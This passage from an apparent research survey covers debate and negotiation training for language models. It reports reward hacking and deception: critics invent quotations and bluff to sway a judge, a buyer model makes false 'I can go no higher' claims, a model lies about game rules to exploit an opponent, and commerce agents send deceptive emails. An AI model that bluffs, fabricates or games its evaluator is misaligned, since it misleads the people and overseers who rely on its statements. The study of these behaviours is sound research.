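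A stable reward in self-play can hide cycling, so Kenton and colleagues also tested cross-play between nearby checkpoints. Against a fixed critic, later proposers won more often until about 40% of the way through training. Critics stopped clearly improving against a fixed proposer after about 25% of training. The researchers saw no clear sign of cycling.

### Weaker judges and an added rebuttal

A critic that helps a fairly capable judge might overwhelm a weaker one. To test this, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this weakened judge faster than the ordinary one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the proposer's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With a rebuttal, the proposer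 reached almost the same accuracy under the weakened judge as it did under the ordinary judge without a rebuttal. In preliminary tests, the rebuttal did not help the ordinary judge.

With the weakened judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and put its accusations in capitals. The proposer's rebuttal was in the same style. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it could read both sides, so the rebuttal improved the verdicts even though neither player had become more honest.

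Speaking order may explain part of the difference from the Qwen3 run, where the critic spoke last in the longer debate and the judge got worse. Here the proposer spoke last. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure, but Irving and colleagues had already found that speaking last was an advantage in their digit game.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed some proposers to give a wrong final answer and make it convincing, which at first greatly lowered their accuracy. Training then brought accuracy back to about the same peak as before, with or without a critic, although the critic again helped the judge stay reliable. It was apparently easier to win by solving the problem correctly than by defending a deliberate mistake.

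Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict in debates with the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge often believed it, yet the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary debate. These players were following an instruction that training could easily override, so the results may not apply to a model that has learned to deceive for its own reasons, a case they leave for later work.

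### Keeping the critic from taking over

The positive results depended on a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, according to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

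Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a particular solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing them more the further they ran over. All three limits worked about equally well. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

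A short critique is often enough to expose an error. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer claimed a minimum value for an expression in three positive numbers. The critic pointed out that no three positive numbers could produce that value, and the judge ruled against the solution. A subtle error in a long argument may take more than 100 words to explain. The limit prevents one kind of hacking by restricting both honest and dishonest critiques. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important open problem to find a less restrictive way to balance the game.

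One alternative is to slow the stronger player's learning instead of shortening its responses. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes a related game where a judge learns to tell a generator's answers from reference answers, and the generator learns to produce answers that the judge mistakes for references. A gate skips some of the judge's updates so that the judge doesn't get too far ahead of the generator, but it can skip only a limited number in a row. The judge also trains on some of the generator's older answers so that it can still recognise them. On integer multiplication, this method matched training with verifiable rewards. Debate training could use a similar gate for the critic, but a critic that learns slowly could still eventually find the judge's weaknesses.

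How much a dishonest critic matters depends on the purpose of the training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They would accept a critic that lies as long as the proposer's answers become more accurate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. In their experiment, however, the two roles share one set of weights. A model that practises bluffing as a critic might also bluff in other situations, and measuring the accuracy of first answers would not reveal it.

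Debate also takes more training than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and used only half of each batch to train solutions, so the proposer peaked later. The smaller Qwen3 run cost about $250 for 100 steps, not counting any repeats with other seeds or settings.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Freezing the critic would avoid much of this trouble, since a frozen critic can't learn to hack the judge, but the evidence conflicts on whether a frozen critic helps the proposer. In the best-of-N tests, Arcadia Alignment found that a frozen critic gave the proposer about as much benefit as an optimised one. In preliminary training runs, Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics were no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. They conclude that the critic has to train together with the proposer.

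The two results are compatible because best-of-N treats each question separately, so the proposer can't learn what a fixed critic tends to miss. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its selection pressure may have been too weak to show the benefit of a better critic, and that it had too few samples to detect a small benefit.

*RLAC* provides more direct evidence that a proposer learns to evade a frozen critic. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic reads a generated biography or program and names one fact or test case that it expects to fail. An outside validator checks this claim. If the critic has found a real error, it earns 1 and the generator earns 0, and otherwise the payoffs are reversed. The biography results below are for a 4-billion-parameter model writing eight sentences:

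| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| Random labels from the validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

With the frozen critic, the generator had the highest share of correct facts, but partly because it stated fewer facts. With a trained critic, the generator made far fewer errors than at the start and gave more correct information. By round 16, about 81% of the facts that the frozen critic challenged were correct, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. The frozen critic had largely stopped finding errors, although many remained.

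The same thing happened with code. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. The effect on the final programs was small. The generator solved 93.3% of the 164 problems in a standard benchmark with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

A frozen critic can therefore help at first, but it becomes less useful as the proposer learns what it misses. This doesn't fully explain the failures Kenton and colleagues saw. They give few details of those runs, and their frozen critics were models accessed through an API, so they may also have differed from the trained critic in ability. A fairer test would freeze a copy of the starting policy and keep everything else the same. Updating that copy every few hundred steps might keep it useful while giving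 it less opportunity to hack the judge.

Because *RLAC* uses an outside validator, a false criticism earns nothing, however persuasive it sounds. When a judge decides instead, training a critic improves both its ability to find errors and its ability to mislead. With random verdicts, the trained generator ended up slightly worse than the untrained model (last row of the table).

### Teaching a critic to be right

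Another way to prevent false critiques is to reward the critic for accurate verdicts instead of for winning. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a frozen proposer, using the true answers. A critic trained to classify solutions directly as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, which suggests that the persuasive but false critiques in these experiments don't simply reflect an inability to recognise errors. They then rewarded a critic for persuading the frozen judge of the correct verdict, but it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or its verdicts too hard to change.

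Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried the same idea in a prover-estimator debate, where the estimator's task is to give accurate probabilities. They used questions about short stories and trained separate copies of small Llama models. For each subclaim, the estimator gave a probability p and lost (y − p)², where y was the true value (1 or 0) supplied by larger models. An estimator that always answers 0.5 loses 0.25 per subclaim, and a well-informed one should lose less.

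Neither player learned reliably. With the smallest model (1 billion parameters), the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its policy barely changed from the starting model. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each a probability close to 0.5.

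Guan and Hou see this as a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what a model can learn through gradient-based training. The experiment can't establish that, because the prover barely changed and so didn't respond to its incentives in either direction. It also couldn't break a claim into relevant parts, which the game in the theory requires. The results show that a reward with the right equilibrium is not enough, and that developers should check the quality of the subclaims before training on them.

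### Tasks without checkable answers

All the debates in these training runs were about questions with known answers, because the researchers needed those answers to detect hacking. Debate is intended for tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research or decisions that involve value judgements. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one on such tasks.

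A theoretical result in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even rare judging errors could cause many mistakes when debaters have to learn the correct answers from verdicts alone. Suppose the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge. For any d above 1, there are problems in which k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 10 and the judge errs in 100 of 10,000 debates (1%), the learner could make on the order of 1,000 mistakes (10%), ignoring constant factors. The error rate of a learner that sees labels directly can approach the error rate of the labels. The problems constructed in the paper are worst cases, and nobody has measured how closely language-model training resembles them.

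Lechner and colleagues also construct problems that opposed debaters can never learn, but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments that reveal how the judge decides, rather than choosing them to win as opposed debaters do. Competition is therefore not always better for learning from a judge's feedback.

The closest experiment on tasks without checkable answers uses a cooperative critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic and a writer on creative writing and long research reports. A judge reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision together, then scores the critic from 1 to 10 on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on it and that aspect of the text improves. The writer then learns to prefer successful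 revisions to its first drafts. The two train in turns, so the critic can adjust as the writer's abilities change.

This approach raised an 8-billion-parameter writer's score on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, from 72.33 to 76.72. A critic that kept learning did better than one trained once and frozen, which agrees with the results on adversarial critics. A trained 8-billion-parameter critic also did better than an untrained one with 120 billion parameters. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues found that larger critics wrote critiques that looked better in isolation but did little to improve the revisions, perhaps because the writer couldn't carry out even accurate advice.

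The critic in this experiment is rewarded only when a revision improves the work, so it has no incentive to condemn good work. But language models supplied both the training reward and the benchmark scores, and both may favour the same superficial features. This makes the writing gains weaker evidence of real improvement than gains in mathematical accuracy are.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose a similar check for debate on such tasks. They would train a small policy with a small judge and measure progress with a more powerful judge not used in training. This would expose tactics that fool only the small judge, but tactics that exploit errors both judges share would still look like progress.

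## Training by negotiation

Negotiation can be scored without a judge, whereas a debate needs one to decide which side is right. A program can calculate what the final deal is worth to each player from the values or price limits it assigned at the start. The reward is therefore verifiable, and persuasive language raises a player's reward only if it leads the other player to accept worse terms. This rules out judge hacking, although a player can still gain from its counterpart's mistakes.

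Both sides can also lose in a negotiation, whereas a debate always has a winner. Two negotiators who fail to agree usually score nothing, even if many possible deals would have helped them both. Each player has to weigh holding out for better terms against the risk of no deal. A player's own payoff also doesn't show whether another deal would have been better for everyone.

### Deal or No Deal

In the game from Lewis and colleagues, two players might have to divide two books, one hat and three balls. Suppose each ball is worth 3 points to Ann, the hat 1 and the books nothing, while each book is worth 3 points to Ben, and the hat and each ball 1. If Ann takes the balls and Ben takes the rest, she scores 9 and he scores 7. The opposite split gives her only 1 and him 3. Because the values are private, each player has to infer the other's from the conversation.

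Lewis and colleagues first trained a small neural network to imitate people playing the game. Their dataset holds 5,805 dialogues from 2,236 scenarios, according to *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019). They then used reinforcement learning to raise the probability of every word in dialogues that ended in a good deal for the network.

The score depends only on the final division, so it doesn't reward the bots for using English. When both bots learned, their language drifted. Freezing one of them helped prevent this, because the learner would lose deals if its partner could no longer interpret its messages. Lewis and colleagues also kept training the learner to produce humanlike text alongside the reinforcement learning.

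The best bot also planned ahead. Before each message, it generated several candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation many times for each, and sent the one with the highest expected score. Against people, it got the better deal about as often as the worse one, and most of them did not realise they were talking to a bot. It sometimes feigned interest in a worthless item so that it could concede it later, a tactic the researchers had not programmed.

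### Counting the other player's score

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to this game with a language model, GPT-3.5, and let both sides learn. They also varied how much each player cared about the other's result. If the players score X and Y points, their payoffs are

R₁ = X + λY and R₂ = Y + λX

A deal worth 6 points to one player and 4 to the other then gives:

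| λ | Kind of game | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mixed motives | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | Cooperative | 10 | 10 |
| −1 | Strictly competitive | 2 | −2 |

The value of λ can change which deal a player prefers. Suppose the first player can choose between a deal that gives it 7 points and the other player 2, and one that gives it 5 and the other player 8. It prefers the first deal when λ = 0, by 7 to 5, and the second when λ = 1, by 13 to 9. The preference switches at λ = 1/3, where both deals are worth about 7.7.

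In each round of training, two identical copies of the model played 500 games. Liao and colleagues kept the dialogues in which a player scored above the round's average, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated this up to ten times. The method works much like STaR, except that it selects for above-average scores instead of correct answers. To test the models with people, they hired about 60 crowd workers and paid them mostly by the points they earned.

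| Game | Partner | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed motives | Copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Mixed motives | Person | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | Copy of itself | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative | Person | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Cooperative scores are higher partly because they count both players' points. GPT-4, without any training on the game, scored 4.3 and 8.8 when playing itself.

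Most of these gains came from reaching valid agreements more often rather than from better bargaining. At the start, the two copies of GPT-3.5 agreed in only 6.8% of games, often failing because they invented items or submitted proposals that did not match. After training on the mixed-motive game, they agreed in 96.4%. Dividing the average score by the agreement rate gives about 6 points per completed deal both before and after training. The filter kept games that scored above average, and the average in the first round was only 0.4, so any deal worth even one point passed. The model therefore learned to complete deals before it learned to improve them.

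The games with people support this. Scores rose over the rounds of training, with a correlation of 0.29, but the correlation fell to −0.04 when Liao and colleagues left out games that ended without a deal. Only 49% of mixed-motive games with people ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, where neither player could do better without making the other worse off. The cooperative game was a partial exception. In self-play, its points per deal rose from about 10 to 13, probably because the players often told each other their exact values.

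After fine-tuning on 300 human dialogues from the original dataset, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 with people, almost as high as the 4.9 it scored after self-play from scratch. Adding two rounds of self-play after the fine-tuning raised the score from 4.8 to 5.7, and a third round lowered it to 5.5. Self-play needs a model that can already make some deals. Two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, scored above zero too rarely to improve even in the first round.

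### Why strict competition failed

With λ = −1, the model got better at reaching deals with itself but did no better against GPT-4. In preliminary tests with people, it failed to reach a deal in about 95% of games.

The model had learned to submit the other player's share instead of its own, which works only if the other player makes the same mistake. If two copies of the model agree that the first gets two of three books and the second gets one, the first submits one and the second submits two. The game accepts the deal because the proposals add up to three. But if a person agrees to take one book, the person and the model both submit one, and the deal fails because the proposals add up to only two.

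Liao and colleagues blame the shortage of successful games. When few games earn a positive score, those that pass the filter may have succeeded for a bad reason, which training then reinforces. The payoffs contribute to the shortage. With λ = −1, any unequal deal gives one player less than zero, so that player would do better to refuse. Each player can secure zero by never agreeing, and the theoretical guarantee for zero-sum games ensures no more than that here. A strategy can therefore be optimal in this version of the game even if it is useless for negotiating.

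### A buyer that learns against a fixed seller

More recent experiments mostly train one side and keep the other fixed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products from an untrained copy of the same model. The buyer has a private budget B and the seller a private cost C. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

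R = (B − P) / |B − C|

with a minimum of −1. With a budget of $50, a cost of $30 and a price of $35, the reward is 15/20 = 0.75. Paying the full $50 earns 0, and so does leaving without a deal.

In some negotiations the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget. If the budget is $30 and the cost is $50, even the lowest possible price, $50, gives the buyer a reward of −20/20 = −1, so the buyer should walk away. An offer above the budget also ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. The system blocks any reply in which the seller would sell below cost. Otherwise, the buyer could have earned high rewards by confusing the seller into giving its goods away.

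The buyer's behaviour went through four phases:

1. **Low opening offers (iterations 0–12).** The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. It soon learned to open much lower and to keep more of the available savings.
2. **Deadlock (12–20).** Its offers became so low that the seller often refused to deal. Conversations grew longer, and the reward stopped rising because failed negotiations cancelled out the occasional bargain.
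3. **Concession (20–30).** The buyer opened slightly higher and closed more deals.
4. **Persuasion (30–60).** Opening offers fell again, but this time the buyer kept the seller talking and still closed about 90% of the deals that could benefit both sides.

The reward explains the move from the second phase to the third. If a moderate offer always succeeds and earns 0.5, a bold offer that would earn 0.9 is worth making only if it succeeds more than 56% of the time.

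For one beauty product, the buyer had a budget of $56. Before training, it opened at $50 and offered the full $56 on its next turn. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and told the seller, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted $30. The buyer's claim was false, but the reward depends only on the price, so a bluff lowers the reward only if it loses the deal.

Liu and colleagues call the last phase advanced persuasion. Their measurements fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the buyer learned this seller gives way if pressed long enough. Running the same offers without the accompanying messages would help distinguish between the two explanations.

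Some of the skill does carry over to other sellers:

| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | GPT-5.4 buyer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training seller | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| Training seller, told to beg | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| Training seller, told to insult | 0.499 | 0.126 |
| Training seller, told to refuse nearly everything | 0.117 | −0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 0.182 |

The GPT-5.4 buyer and seller in this table both used the high reasoning setting. Against that seller, the trained buyer closed 75.0% of negotiations and the GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91.4%. Any deal priced between cost and budget creates the same total value, B − C, and the price only determines how the buyer and seller split it. So the trained buyer earned more for itself than the GPT-5.4 buyer did, but let more deals fail.

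This is training through interaction, because the buyer's reward depends on what the seller does. Although both models started with the same weights, it is not self-play in the usual sense, because the seller never learns and never adopts the buyer's new tactics. Training therefore does not push the buyer to prepare for a seller that has learned to resist low offers.

### When walking away and losing money earn the same reward

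Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, also used a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1, partly because two learning negotiators might adapt to each other and settle into a degenerate equilibrium. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters as both buyers and sellers, first to imitate DeepSeek-R1's negotiations with itself, then with GRPO.

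Imitation made the models hold out for better terms, but reinforcement learning then made them more willing to close deals. The 14-billion-parameter seller reached a deal with GPT-4.1 in 97.3% of the negotiations where one was possible before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 22.4% to 40.8% after imitation, then fell to 20.4% after reinforcement learning.

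Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward:

R = 0.5 × (readable commands) + 0.5 × (commands that run) + 0.5 × (consistent offers) + share of surplus

Each part of the reward lies between 0 and 1, so a deal at a loss earns a surplus reward of zero, the same as walking away. A seller with a cost of $50 therefore gets the same surplus reward for accepting an offer of $30 as for refusing it. When no profitable deal was possible, the 8-billion-parameter seller still made a deal with the unfamiliar o3-mini in 4.0% of negotiations before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14-billion-parameter seller stayed at or below 0.25%. Liu and colleagues' penalty of −1 avoids this flaw, and their buyer exceeded its budget in 0.1% of test negotiations, down from 10.35% before training.

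The missing penalty explains the bad deals better than it explains the lost surplus. The larger seller gained by closing more deals. After imitation, its share of the surplus was at most about 68% in any price range, or no more than 34% of the available surplus per negotiation once multiplied by the deal rate. After reinforcement learning, its share was 40.2% and its deal rate 99.0%, so it earned about 40% per negotiation.

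The smaller buyer got worse with reinforcement learning. After imitation, it closed 69.8% of possible deals and earned an average of 40.8% of the surplus in those deals, or about 28% of all the available surplus. After reinforcement learning, it could not have earned more than 20.4% even by closing every deal. Rewarding surplus should not by itself make the buyer earn less. The reward's three terms for format and consistency make up 1.5 of the possible 2.5 points, so they may have had too much influence, but the experiment did not test this.

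The choice of fixed opponent also matters. In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five untrained models, GPT-4.1 as seller agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3 where no profitable deal existed. If the system does not block such deals, a learner that trains against GPT-4.1 can profit from the same weakness. Firm bargaining also need not mean fewer deals. As a seller in the tournament, o3 opened at about three times its cost and then made large concessions, and it had the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had the lowest share and the lowest deal rate.

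### Surplus taken and value created

When price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss. With several issues, the players can create value by trading across them. For example, a car seller might include a service plan that costs the seller little in return for a price the buyer doesn't mind paying.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four Gemma 4 models to sell to frozen copies of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini in negotiations over 7 to 10 issues. The seller's reward was its own utility from the deal, between 0 and 1, or −0.3 if there was no deal, with small deductions for format errors and long conversations. Even the worst contract gave a higher reward than no deal, so the seller never had a reason to walk away.

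Every seller was tested in the same 1,152 negotiations with two buyers it had not encountered before, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the gain over the untrained model rose with size, from 0.001 at 2.3 billion parameters to 0.023 at 4.5 billion, 0.063 at 12 billion and 0.078 at 31 billion. Tripling the learning rate raised the two smaller models' gains to 0.037 and 0.089, so much of the apparent effect of size came from a rate that was too low for the smaller models. Each combination of model and learning rate had only one training run, and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the two larger ones.

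Tabacof and Joglekar also measured what happened to the buyers. The table below covers negotiations in which both the trained and the untrained seller reached a deal. Rows may not add up because of rounding.

| Seller | Learning rate | Change for seller | Change for buyer | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 10⁻⁶ | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion | 10⁻⁶ | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
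| 4.5 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3 billion | 10⁻⁵ | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

The two 31-billion-parameter sellers gained almost the same amount, 0.078 and 0.080, but one took nearly all of it from the buyer and the other created about half of it. Because the seller's reward doesn't distinguish these outcomes, a developer who wants negotiators that create value has to measure both sides' results, even when training only one side. Rewarding the joint total is the obvious next step, but a negotiator trained that way may give too much away to a selfish one.

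The last row also shows the danger of training against one family of models. The smallest seller, when trained at ten times the original learning rate, scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers, than against Claude Sonnet 5. The difference was 0.032 to 0.079 for the other sellers of that size. The seller trained at the higher rate also began 53.4% of its turns with "I appreciate" and left fragments of code in 91.6% of its messages. Its average score over both buyers still rose, so only the separate scores showed that the gain depended on the opponent.

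### What changes when both sides learn

A fixed counterpart gives the learner a steady target, but it can't adapt when the learner finds a weakness. *Breaking the Impasse* instead has one policy play both sides of three language games, one of which is a zero-sum negotiation game like SPIRAL's.

Training on the negotiation game often stalled. The model's rewards and the length of its games developed normally, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. The outcomes had become nearly uniform, which the paper measures by match entropy:

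H = −(p_win log p_win + p_draw log p_draw + p_loss log p_loss) / log 3

H is 1 when wins, draws and losses are equally common, and 0 when every game ends the same way. If 98% of games are draws and the rest are split equally between wins and losses, H is about 0.10. A role's baseline then almost equals its usual payoff, so most games produce no training signal.

The paper's remedy, DEPT, keeps a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of each role's payoffs. When the two averages agree and match entropy is low, DEPT subtracts the highest value the fast average has reached from the payoff of the most common outcome, and the lowest value from the payoffs of rarer outcomes. Suppose these values are 0.3 and −0.3 and nearly every game is a draw. With the adjustment at full strength, a draw counts as 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 instead of 0, and a win as 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. Training therefore moves the model away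 from the play that has been producing draws.

In the negotiation game, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DEPT had an average win rate of 32.4% against three outside models, compared with 16.8% for SPIRAL and 20.7% for the best earlier method. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 31.9%, compared with 17.3% for SPIRAL. However, DEPT can't distinguish a bad habit from a correct solution, because match entropy would also be low in a game that two good players should always draw.

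Scoring a negotiation as a win or a loss also gives players no reason to seek trades that benefit both sides. If two players are tied, a trade that adds five points to each earns neither a reward, while a trade that adds one point to only one player makes that player the winner. These results are therefore better evidence about self-play in zero-sum language games than about bargaining where both sides can benefit.

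Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, kept the shared interests and let both sides learn. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins over several rounds. Private rock-paper-scissors hands determine which player values each coin at 10 and which values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then each demand a number of coins. If they demand more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their demands.

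If both players demand all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins less asks for none, the other earns 100 and the average rises to 50. Which player values the coins more changes at random, so both earn more over time if each yields when the coins are worth less to them. But in any single round, a player earns more by demanding all ten coins, whatever the other does.

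Ordinary reinforcement learning led every model Piche and colleagues tested to the greedy outcome, in this game and two others. In Trust-and-Split, the players told each other their hands honestly and then both demanded all the coins. But against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort, a 7-billion-parameter model steadily gained at the larger model's expense, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. Exploitation can therefore look successful against a fixed opponent, but two learners that both adopt it end up in the poor equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

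### Opponent shaping

Rewarding both players for the total, as Liao and colleagues do when they set λ = 1, solves the problem only if the other player has also learned to cooperate. Opponent shaping instead drops the assumption that the environment is stationary, treats the other players as learners, and tries to influence what they learn (*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, 2026).

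Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment. For player 1 at time t, the method replaces the usual advantage A₁ (the payoff minus a baseline) with

A₁ + βγ·S·A₂

Here A₂ is the other player's advantage from the same moment, and S is the sum of player 1's earlier advantages, with more weight on recent ones. γ is the discount on later rewards, and β is the weight on the extra term.

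Suppose giving up some coins has an advantage of −1 for player 1 and +4 for player 2, and βγ is 0.5. If the game has been going well for player 1 and S is 2, the concession counts as −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 3, so training encourages it. If S is −2, it counts as −5, so training discourages it more strongly than it would with player 1's advantage of −1 alone. The player learns to be generous when things have gone well and to retaliate when they haven't, much like the tit-for-tat strategy.

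The average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split show the difference from a fixed payoff:

| Training objective | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy player | Greedy player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Players trained to maximize the sum of payoffs do best with each other, but a greedy player takes most of the value from them. Advantage Alignment gives up some of the joint payoff to protect against such players. Piche and colleagues froze an Advantage Alignment player and trained a new, selfish model against it. The new model learned to cooperate because greedy play no longer earned it more. Training a fresh opponent is a good test for any negotiator, since the opponent can learn to exploit weaknesses that a fixed set of opponents might miss.

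The extra term was essential. When Piche and colleagues set β to zero but still drew some opponents from a pool of past versions, every run became greedy. The pool mattered in a different game, where players divide several kinds of items without talking. The average payoff in that game was 111.4 with the full method and 82.7 without the pool, which is about what greedy play earned.

The method is not yet reliable. Qwen 2.5 still learned a greedy strategy in two of eight runs, and an Olmo 3 model ended up producing malformed text in all three of its runs, although the researchers had not tuned the settings for that model. Training also needs both players' rewards. A developer can supply these in a simulation, but two companies training rival negotiators probably wouldn't share them.

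Shaping another model's learning does not necessarily benefit that model, either. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) introduces ShapeLLM, a method in which one model learns to steer another's learning by repeatedly playing simple matrix games with it. According to the paper, this could encourage cooperation, but it could also let an adversary exploit a model that keeps learning after deployment.

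## Checking what behaviour has emerged

The negotiating buyer bluffed, and the proposer in a debate invented praise for its own solution, though neither was told to. How to remove such behaviour depends on its cause. New partners may break a habit that two models learned by training with each other, but may change nothing if the model had the habit before training or would learn it against any fixed opponent.

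### What counts as emergent

A behaviour is emergent if it is stable, arises because the players adapt to each other, and isn't specified by the reward or the prompt. The language drift in *Deal or No Deal?* is emergent by this definition because it appeared when both bots learned. The buyer's four bargaining phases are not, because its seller never changed. Judge hacking doesn't require mutual adaptation either, since it can develop in a single proposer facing a frozen judge.

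Language models also bring existing habits to their interactions with each other. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 13 leading models in a simulated vending-machine business. In each run, several models competed for the same customers for a year and could email each other. They were told to make a profit, and their instructions didn't mention deception or collusion. A classifier labelled 12.6% of the 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims. Receiving such an email raised the odds of a misaligned reply by a factor of 1.65.

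These models had not trained together, so a similar rate after self-play would not show that self-play caused the behaviour. A developer therefore needs to run the model in the same game, with the same prompt, before and after self-play, and report the change. The prompt matters because it can also affect the rate. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), telling bidding agents that deception was allowed made them deceive more often, but did not help them win.

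### Escalation

In escalation, each new strategy creates a problem that the other side learns to solve. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic example, a hide-and-seek experiment at OpenAI. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and two ramps. Players can move objects and lock them in place. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each game, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

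After that, each hider earns +1 at every step while the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. Players lose 10 points for straying too far outside the play area, but the reward has no term for using boxes or ramps. All players used the same network weights and learned by self-play.

| Games played | New strategy | Problem for the other side |
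|---|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run | Hiders in the open are easy to see |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | Seekers can't see inside |
| About 100 million | Seekers climb over the walls with ramps | Shelters are no longer safe |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | Seekers have no ramp near the shelter |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | Any loose box can carry a seeker |
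| Later | Hiders lock every box before building | No further strategy appeared |

These players had no earlier training, and each strategy was useful only because of the one before it. A seeker that had only met hiders who ran away would have gained nothing from using a ramp. Baker and colleagues expected ramp locking to be the last stage, but seekers then learned to ride boxes. This worked only because the simulation let a player move while standing on a box it was holding. The players learned to exploit this flaw in the physics through the same process that taught them to build shelters.

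The reward was a poor guide to what behaviour had emerged. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues point out that rating systems such as Elo, which estimate strength from wins and losses, can show that players are improving but not whether they have learned anything new.

They therefore retrained the players on five other tasks in the same simulated world. On three of them, the hide-and-seek players did slightly better than players trained from scratch and players trained to explore. On shelter building, which hiders had practised for millions of games, the hide-and-seek players learned slightly more slowly than players trained from scratch and reached the same final score. So complex behaviour in the original game is weak evidence of a reusable skill.

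### Private conventions

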